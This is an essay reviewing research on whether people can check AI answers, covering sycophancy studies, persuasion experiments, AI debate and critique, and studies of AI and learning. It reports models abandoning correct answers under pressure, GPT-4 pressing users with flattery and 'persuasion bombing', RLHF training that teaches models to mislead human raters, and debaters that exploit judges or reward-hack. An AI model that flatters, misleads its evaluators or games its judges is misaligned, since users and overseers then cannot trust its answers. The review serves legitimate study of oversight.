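*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in which novices and experts worked on improving a chatbot. Novices matched the experts on some of the simpler sorting tasks, but experts contributed more when the work required judgement about the field, such as inventing new categories of request or writing suitable replies. This fits the difference between bounded and open-ended checks fairly well, though the participants were improving the chatbot rather than looking for errors in its answers.

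*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that 28 physicians at four levels of experience differed significantly when they diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease without AI. After they saw an AI's suggested diagnoses, the differences were no longer significant. That is good news for junior doctors' patients, but it doesn't show that the juniors had learned to judge the AI, since the radiologists were also nearly level when the suggestions were right. With seven physicians at each level, the study could also easily have missed a real difference.

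### Puzzles that people could have checked

To measure how many errors people miss because they don't check, an experimenter needs errors that people can spot without subject knowledge. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Checking the answer only takes adding up the prices, which nearly any adult can do.

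In three preregistered experiments (the plans were published before the data were collected), participants worked through seven puzzles with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, available in a window beside each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short explanation. Participants could use ChatGPT or ignore it.

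The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no AI. The second, with 485, put some people under a time limit. The third, with 450, gave some people 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The main results of the first and third were:

| | Correct with no AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers overruled | Right AI answers overruled |
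| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% | 7.8% |

The accuracy columns cover every puzzle, including those where people could have consulted the AI but didn't. The overruling columns cover only the puzzles where people consulted it, a little over half of them in the first experiment. On those puzzles, people followed the AI's wrong answer about four times in five.

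That figure doesn't measure how much harm the AI did, because people would probably have got many of the same puzzles wrong without it. More than half of the answers from people with no AI were wrong, and the AI's wrong answers were the ones the puzzles tempt people to give. Wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. By this rough calculation, people would probably have got about 53 of every 80 puzzles wrong anyway when they followed a wrong answer from the AI.

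With payment and feedback, people overruled 42.3% of wrong answers, up from 20.0%, and a smaller share of right answers. If overruling counts as flagging, $d'$ rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. This is strong evidence that much of the failure in the other groups came from not checking the answers.

Wrong AI answers still lowered the scores of people who received payment and feedback. They would have got 64.2% right alone but got 45.5% right when the AI was wrong, a bigger drop than in the unpaid group. They had become better at the puzzles overall, so they had more correct answers to lose. Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. Feedback also told people right away when the AI had misled them. Users rarely find out that quickly, and the borrower might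 not learn about the £371 for five years, if ever.

A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among the 315 people who consulted the AI at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the AI was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit hardly changed how often people followed wrong answers (74.6% without it and 72.3% with it). A reliable AI was very useful to people in a hurry, since those who consulted it and got right answers were more accurate (71.3%) than people with unlimited time and no AI (46.9%).

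In the first experiment, people with access to the AI averaged 77.0% confidence in their answers, against 65.3% for people without it, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more of its wrong answers weren't significantly less confident. In the third experiment, confidence on individual puzzles was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. More confident answers were more often correct, but people's confidence did little to warn them that the AI had misled them.

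In the pooled results, people were more likely to resist the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI less, scored higher on a short intelligence test, or said they enjoyed thinking hard. The second experiment alone found no clear link between following the AI and either intelligence or enjoyment of thinking. Those two traits are closer to general reasoning ability and inclination than to knowledge of any subject, which is somewhat encouraging for people who believe in teaching critical thinking. But subject knowledge is of almost no use in solving puzzles like these.

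Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. Across all their data, they counted surrender in 73.2% of the cases where someone consulted an AI that gave a wrong answer. People overruled the AI and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of these cases, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. However, Shaw and Nave counted anyone who followed the wrong answer as surrendering, which would include someone who thought hard and made the same mistake.

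Following the AI could also have been sensible. Someone who gets fewer than half of such puzzles right, and has found that ChatGPT usually gets them right, does well to follow it. But the experimenters had secretly made it much worse than usual. They accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy, and note that their experiments covered one kind of puzzle in a single session.

The puzzles show that people will often accept a wrong answer they could have tested in seconds. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, where errors are much rarer, the stakes are sometimes much higher, and people choose what to ask. They also don't show what would happen with the fishing quota from Osano's paper, because no payment would make someone notice an uncertain growth rate if they had never heard that surveys go wrong.

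### What users do and what they say

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but researchers usually don't know which answers were wrong. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its AI, Claude, from one week in January. It used another AI model to check each conversation for 11 behaviours from Dakan and Feller's framework, such as clarifying a goal or questioning an answer.

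In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, code or an app. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, the share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations. But users were less likely to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points), check facts (by 3.7 points) or point out missing context (by 5.2 points).

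One explanation is that people question work less when it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a page, or that users may have checked the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a colleague the draft. The last possibility seriously weakens the index as evidence that people don't check. A programmer who runs the code has checked it better than one who asks Claude to explain its reasoning, but only the second check would appear in the data. The company also warns that its users that week were probably early adopters, that its yes-or-no classification misses nuance, and that its findings are correlations.

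In September, Anthropic published *How people check Claude's work*, which is based on interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its courses. About half described checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, a test, another person or another AI. Sixty-two people named something that made checking difficult, most often a lack of expertise in the subject. The researchers had expected the most common answer to be lack of time. Some people without technical backgrounds said Claude had led them through building software when they couldn't tell good code from bad. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about a garden.

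These answers support the view that people need subject knowledge, but interviews would tend to favour that view anyway. People can report that they felt they didn't know enough. They are less likely to say that they couldn't be bothered to check, and they can't describe errors they never noticed. Anthropic makes no claim about how common its findings are among AI users generally. The participants were volunteers, most of them experienced users, and 35 of the 129 didn't finish the interview. An AI conducted the interviews and did most of the sorting of answers into themes, and people reviewed a sample.

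People who are asked whether they can check an answer may also misjudge their ability. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The questions included four maths problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest, a percentages problem, and 47.8% on the hardest, which involved finding the best plan within a set of limits.

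On the hardest problem, the share of people who thought their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share whose answer was correct. The share who said they could prove their answer correct was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it. People seem to have had some sense that they couldn't check their answers, but most still believed them. Hümmer and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could check a solution, and they had no group without AI. They also asked only the people who had used ChatGPT about their confidence, so the shares may describe somewhat different groups. This was a pilot study, and accuracy may have fallen mainly because the problems got harder.

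### An experiment that would separate the two

The missing experiment would show the same AI errors to people who differ in subject knowledge but have had the same amount of training in checking. It could use two professions and two subjects. For example, nurses and mortgage advisers could both judge AI answers about drug doses and about loans. Each person would be an expert in one subject and close to a novice in the other, so differences in intelligence, caution and trust in AI would largely cancel out. Comparing doctors with the public would not isolate the effect of subject knowledge, because doctors have also spent years learning to question evidence.

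The answers should include two kinds of mistake, along with plenty of correct answers to measure false alarms. Some mistakes, such as a total that doesn't match the monthly payments, would need only a limited check. Others, such as recommending a cheap loan that is unsuitable for somebody whose income varies, would need a more open-ended one.

Everyone would first judge the answers without any hint. The experimenters would then show each person the wrong answers they had accepted, say that each contained a mistake, and pay them to find it. To score, people would have to name the actual fault. If a nurse found the mistake in a loan answer only at this stage, she hadn't looked properly before. If she still couldn't find it, she probably lacked the knowledge.

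If each profession did much better in its own subject at first, but the gap nearly closed once people knew where to look, then lack of knowledge would mainly be stopping people from looking. A prompt or an automatic test could then do much of what expertise does. If the gap stayed just as wide, the second premise of the case against outsourcing judgement would be well supported. The results so far suggest that the gap would close for mistakes with a bounded check and stay open for the others, but that is a guess based on students, salespeople and radiologists who did quite different tasks.

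Participants in a study of AI errors expect to find some, so such an experiment would exaggerate how carefully people check AI answers in daily life. To measure everyday checking, researchers would have to plant mistakes at a realistic rate in people's normal work, with their consent and with someone ready to correct the mistakes before they did harm. If 1 answer in 100 were wrong, each participant would have to go through about 1,000 answers to encounter ten mistakes.

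## Whether questioning an AI exposes its mistakes

People without subject knowledge miss many of an AI's errors when they read its answers, but they might still find some by questioning it. This works only if the AI responds differently when it is wrong than when it is right. If it drops every answer when questioned, or defends every answer, the user learns nothing about which ones were wrong.

### Challenging the answer

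The easiest way to challenge an AI's answer is to ask "are you sure?" According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues tried this in 2023 on ten models and seven classification tasks, and the models changed 46% of their answers on average. That figure doesn't show whether the question made the answers worse, because a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake.

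Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both kinds of change. They gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, each with a single correct answer. They then replied "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!", without hinting at what the mistake might be.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
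| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Expressing mild doubt halved GPT-5.2's score. Doubt had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a flat contradiction made it abandon most of its right answers. When Gemini 3 Pro changed an answer, the change was usually an improvement, whereas GPT-5.2's changes were usually mistakes, so a user who doesn't know how a model tends to respond to questioning can't interpret a change of answer.

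A model keeping its answer when questioned is also weak evidence that the answer is right. Gemini 3 Pro was right 84.5% of the time before it was asked "Are you sure?", and the answers it kept were right about 87% of the time. It did not correct 24 of its 31 wrong answers.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when a challenge helps. If a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right, corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

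$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

This is positive only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. With Saadat and Nemzer's figures for "Are you sure?", that threshold is 95% for Gemini 3 Pro, so the question helped. For GPT-5.2 it is 14%, so the question would help only on problems that the model gets right less than 14% of the time.

Lee also found that models correct more of their mistakes when they are allowed longer replies. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, corrected 12% of its wrong answers when Lee limited its reply to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 43% when it could use 1,024. Challenging the model lowered its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with the short limit and raised it by 5.7 with the long one. But *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two other small models abandoned over 40% of their right answers and corrected only about 13% of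 their wrong ones, so it is hard to generalise even about small models.

By this rule, challenging an AI is less likely to help as the AI improves, because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. If Qwen3-4B had started at 95% accuracy and otherwise responded the same way, the challenge would have lowered its accuracy by almost 11 points. But models may be better at keeping right answers when the questions are easy for them. On a set of science questions where Qwen3-4B started at 86%, it changed only 3.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose after the challenge.

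Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They compared each challenge with an otherwise identical conversation in which the user only asked for the answer again, since models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini switched 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 13 and 22, while Opus 5 hardly changed its answers.

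Moral questions have no answer key, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation under pressure. It showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six polite challenges, up from 15%, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without recalculating. When the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

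A reply that works through the problem again therefore deserves more weight than one that only apologises. An apology is not even a reliable sign that the answer has changed. In Lee's experiment, a model called OLMo-2 began 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 20% of its right answers.

### When the AI argues back

Sometimes the AI responds to questioning with more arguments for its answer. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of its clothing brands a fictitious company should invest in. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

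When consultants questioned a recommendation from GPT-4, the model added supporting statistics. If they kept pushing, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions produced a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. Both points are fair. If several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 may have been right to defend its recommendation, and Walsh gives no count of consultants who accepted something false. (The number of participants also varies between accounts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, so the 72 may be the ones who tried to check the output.)

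The kind of question may partly explain why some models give in at once while GPT-4 held out against consultants. A model can only keep or change its answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can keep producing new arguments for investing in a clothing brand.

An AI can be very good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

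The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

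These AIs had instructions to persuade, and the topics were matters of opinion, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot talks people into a wrong answer. The effect had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, though this decline wouldn't help a borrower who signed a loan agreement on the day of the conversation.

A model can become more convincing without being told to persuade. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after such training. The model got no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

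### Asking for reasons and sources

A user can also ask the AI to explain its answer, which may give the user something to test or may only make the answer sound better. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the AI gave short explanations with its wrong answers, and most people who consulted it still followed those answers. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

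Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found cases where explanations did help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 731 people across five studies worked on mazes with a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier explanations failed partly because they didn't make the AI's answer much easier to check.

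Virk and Liu's small survey fits this idea. Most people caught the pricing mistake when the explanation set out the AI's method in steps, but fewer did when it also listed technical alternatives. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly on ordinary chatbot answers. Researchers could test it by giving people the same wrong answers with explanations of equal length, only half of which contain a figure or passage that people could check in a minute.

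Being able to question an AI that cites sources doesn't always help people spot its mistakes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In one condition, each person talked with a single AI adviser over three rounds and could question it. The adviser cited sources and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. People's accuracy was 61.4% before the conversation and 60.0% after it.

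That small change combines two large changes in opposite directions. According to the published breakdown, people who talked to an adviser with the right answer went from 62% to 84% correct, while those whose adviser had the wrong answer went from 61% to 37%. In about half of the 140 sessions where someone started out right and the adviser argued against them, the person ended up wrong. Being able to ask questions and see citations did little to help people tell a good adviser from a bad one.

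Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a similar result with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. After people questioned a single adviser about unfamiliar science and technology, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

Both experiments are harsher than ordinary use, because the adviser was wrong half the time and had to defend whatever answer it was given. If the adviser on COVID-19 had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted to it in the same way, they would have been right about 79% of the time. That is much better than the 61% they managed alone, but worse than the 90% they would have got by always believing it.

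*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user questioning one AI is in much the same position as the people in these single-adviser experiments. In its analysis, whether such questioning can work depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a check passes one false claim in five and the person gets the check wrong one time in ten, a false claim has at most a 30% chance of surviving. Three such checks would bring that below 3% if their failures were independent. Asking for the same explanation three times wouldn't achieve this, because the same gap could mislead the user each time.

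A borrower comparing the two loans can check the AI's totals by multiplying out the payments in the lenders' quotes. This catches almost every false total, so the main risk is that the borrower gets the arithmetic wrong. But if the AI says "this loan suits someone in your position", the borrower may have no reliable way to tell if the claim is false.

Asking for an explanation can also make a mistake harder to correct. Huang and Zhang inserted arithmetic with one wrong step into conversations with Sonnet 4.6, as though the model had written it. When a user then disputed the answer, the model was much less likely to abandon it than when the conversation contained the wrong answer without any working. It still corrected the faulty working in 57% of replies to one challenge and 38% of replies to another. In new tests, the protective effect of correct working was unclear, so this may not hold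 widely. But a user who asks for the working and then challenges only the conclusion may get a firmer defence of the same error, so it is probably better to ask about a particular step.

### Bringing in an opponent

In a debate between AIs, two systems argue for different answers. They take turns, and each can attack the other's arguments. A judge who may know little about the subject then decides which answer is right. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

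Suppose one AI says the 5% loan costs less because its rate is lower. Its opponent replies that the borrower would make payments for two more years, and gives the number and size of the payments on each loan. The first AI can say that the monthly payment is lower, but the opponent can agree and point out that the question was about the total. The borrower doesn't have to know in advance that a loan's length matters, because the opponent has a reason to mention it. The borrower only has to multiply the number of payments by their size for each loan and compare the totals.

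When two AI models debate before a judge, the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, because exposing one weak point can be enough to disprove it. Debate fails if the opposing model doesn't notice the weak point, which is more likely when both models make the same errors. It also fails if the judge can't follow the refutation or finds the false argument more convincing.

In early experiments, the debaters had often read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that people who read such debates got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without them. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the same study found that judges with a single adviser did worse as the adviser became more capable, because they agreed with it more. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues showed that people talking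 with an unreliable chatbot could outperform both the chatbot and people working alone. Debate has given less consistent results when the AI's advantage is general ability rather than access to a hidden text.

The study of COVID-19 claims also tested debate. Its 68 participants judged claims after talking with one GPT-4o adviser or with two that took opposite sides, in 448 sessions of each kind. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% with one adviser to 70.1%. Rahman and colleagues chose half the participants for their sceptical views on COVID-19, and debate helped this half about as much as the other.

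Carro and colleagues chose subjects in which few people have expertise, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half their participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

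That is a real improvement, but tossing a coin would have got 50%. Confident people were more often right. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the debate with others, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among those who were at least 75% confident. Combining several people's answers, and giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

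Debate's advantage over a single adviser partly reflects how often the adviser was wrong. If people kept reacting as they did to the COVID-19 claims, their judgements with a single adviser would be more accurate than the 70.1% achieved with debate once the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. Current chatbots easily exceed that threshold on many everyday questions. Assigning sides in a debate also means the judge never learns which answer the AI would have given on its own, which is useful information. Someone who already has an AI's answer may do better to ask a second AI to look for faults in it.

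Training AI with similar methods may also make it less misleading. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that used debate to train models. Kenton and colleagues found that debate led to less reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) than a standard method in which an AI rates the answers. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker AI as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. So debate doesn't remove the problem Wen and colleagues found, that training rewards whatever convinces the judge.

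A user can't safely leave the judging to a weaker AI either. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Using AI as a critic

An AI critic can check an answer without defending a rival one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic of this kind helps weaker AI judges. The paper also cites earlier work in which every method of supervision, including debate, became less successful as the supervised AI grew stronger.

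The wording of a request can change what an AI critic finds. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had AI models judge research proposals and compared their verdicts with experts'. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted every sound proposal and caught only 5.4% of the weak ones. When told to be aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. A novice who uses a mild prompt may be falsely reassured, while one who uses a harsh prompt may struggle to tell valid objections from mistaken ones.

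Even experts have mixed experiences with AI critics. At AAAI-26, a major AI conference, organisers added AI reviews to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that people valued the AI reviews for finding technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained that they were too long, dwelt on trivial points and sometimes misread the papers. An author can usually tell when a reviewer has misread the paper, but a novice with an AI's criticism of somebody else's work may have to investigate every point.

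Critics have the most trouble when nobody can test the criticism. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. There was no answer key, so the models' judgements were compared with those of experienced researchers, who had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which the researchers felt confident and the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

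The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, while other researchers would have agreed on an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Nearly all the models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. That leaves only about 4 correct among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues think the models may focus too much on how directly a proposal answers its question. If so, an AI may be least useful for comparing two options that both seem to fit the request.

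TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. It also tests whether an AI can decide which proposal is better overall, which is different from finding a specific flaw. An AI with poor overall judgement may still notice a missing control group. If the user can confirm that flaw, it deserves much more trust than the AI's ranking of the proposals.

### What a novice gains

Suppose the borrower asks "are you sure?" and the AI switches its recommendation to the 6% loan. The new answer is right, but he can't tell that from the switch, and the AI might switch back if he challenges it again. It would be more useful to ask for figures he can compare with the lenders' quotes.

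If a borrower asks an AI for its reasons, a paragraph on how interest works may convince him without helping him check the answer. A source he can open is better, but he still has to see whether it covers total cost or only interest rates.

A second AI could help him most if he asks it to make the best case for the other loan, since it is likely to mention the loan's length, which he hadn't thought of. He can then check the totals himself, so he relies less on his ability to judge arguments.

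He could do the same when deciding whether to borrow at all. One AI might argue that the car would let him take a better-paid job, and another that the repayments would use up his savings. He might learn about a risk he hadn't considered, but the debate experiments used claims with known answers, so they provide no evidence that he would choose better. He would still have to decide how much the job is worth to him and how much risk he can bear.

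## Whether relying on AI keeps judgement from forming

A borrower who has a second AI argue for the other loan may find out that a loan's length affects its cost. If he remembers this, he can check the next recommendation himself. If the case against outsourcing judgement is right, he will often forget it, because the AI did the thinking that would have made it stick in his memory, and somebody who has used AI from the start will have many such gaps. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by having some people learn with AI and others without, then comparing how well the two groups do without it.

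### Why effort might matter

Sweller argues for giving beginners worked examples because people can keep only a few new items in mind at once, though a familiar pattern counts as one item however much it contains. A beginner searching for a solution uses up that capacity keeping track of the goal, the steps so far and the possible next steps. In experiments Sweller and Graham Cooper published in 1985, some algebra students alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one, while others solved every practice problem themselves. The students who had studied solved problems later solved problems of the same type faster and with fewer errors, but the advantage didn't carry over to problems of a different type.

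In experiments Kapur published in 2014, some students had a lesson on a new mathematical idea and then solved problems, while others attempted the problems before the lesson. Both groups learned the procedure well, but those who had struggled with the problems first understood the idea better and were better at applying it to unfamiliar problems.

Kapur also had some students study other students' failed attempts before the lesson, instead of making their own. They learned more than students who started with the lesson, but no more than those who had made the attempts themselves. This suggests that people can learn from criticising an AI's flawed work, but not that they would learn more that way than by trying the problem themselves.

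As Osano noted, both methods leave the thinking to the student. Sweller's students had to solve the next problem alone, so they had a reason to understand the last one, and Kapur's came to the lesson knowing where their own ideas had failed. If an AI sets out the payments on two loans and the borrower then compares the next pair himself, the AI's answer has served as a worked example. Both theories therefore predict harm to learning when people stop thinking once they have the answer, not every time they use AI.

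### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 people who programmed in Python at least once a week. Participants were given two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. One task was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half of the participants could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as they could. Then, without AI, they took a quiz on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

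People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who hadn't. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI didn't save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This result matters most for the dispute, since anyone supervising an AI programmer has to find errors in code. But Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, so the result needs to be replicated.

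They also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six patterns of use, which cover 24 people:

| What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
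| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than people who had no AI. The twelve in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%.

Both sides can use these figures. Those who think reliance on AI keeps judgement from forming can point to the four people who had the AI write everything, finished fastest and learned little. Those who think people can learn to supervise AI can point to the two who also let it write the code, but then questioned it and got the highest scores. The second side has more trouble explaining the four people in the bottom row, who each sent the AI between 5 and 15 requests, many to check their code, and learned least of all. Asking an AI a lot of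 questions evidently doesn't teach much if the user only wants the problem fixed.

The groups are far too small to show which habits work, since the 86% is the average of two people. People also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious about Trio. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work quickly, which gave them little reason to learn. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show what they remembered a week later. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment shows that experienced programmers learned less about one library, but it can't show whether relying on AI would stop someone from ever learning to program.

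GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with tools that write code on their own, because some of their participants seemed to learn from working out what to ask. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish school

Researchers have to assign the way people use AI at random to find out whether it causes the difference. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school. Over four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, one group practised with only textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers and had guidance from teachers built in (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

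KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% lower on a test they took alone. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems, then did about as well on the test as those without AI.

This is good evidence that easy access to answers can reduce learning, because access was assigned at random and students couldn't sort themselves by ability or effort. It is also good evidence that studying with AI needn't do this harm. Students with the hint-giving chatbot got more than twice as many practice problems right as students who worked from a textbook, but did no better on their own. Their teachers couldn't have learned this from the practice scores, which made both chatbots look very successful.

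Later experiments don't support a simple rule that an AI for learners should hold back its answers. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe one in a Stanford review published in November 2026, in which GPT-5 gave 199 American college students feedback on exercises. Those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better on the later test than those who got encouragement and hints first, as Sweller's theory would predict. The feedback was on the students' own work, so they had presumably done some thinking before they saw the answer, whereas the Turkish students could ask for the answer before doing any thinking.

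Making people wait for the AI doesn't reliably help either. In a German experiment in the same review, university students who could use an AI throughout a 25-minute study session outscored those who had to wait ten minutes for it. In another, American graduate students who had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's did no better on the final test than those who could see the AI's hints immediately. These results suggest that a delay by itself is not enough. They don't refute Kapur, whose students had a lesson after their failed attempts.

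### Giving up sooner

AI might also change how hard people try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments in which 1,222 Americans worked on fractions or reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everybody had three more problems to do alone, with the option to skip any of them.

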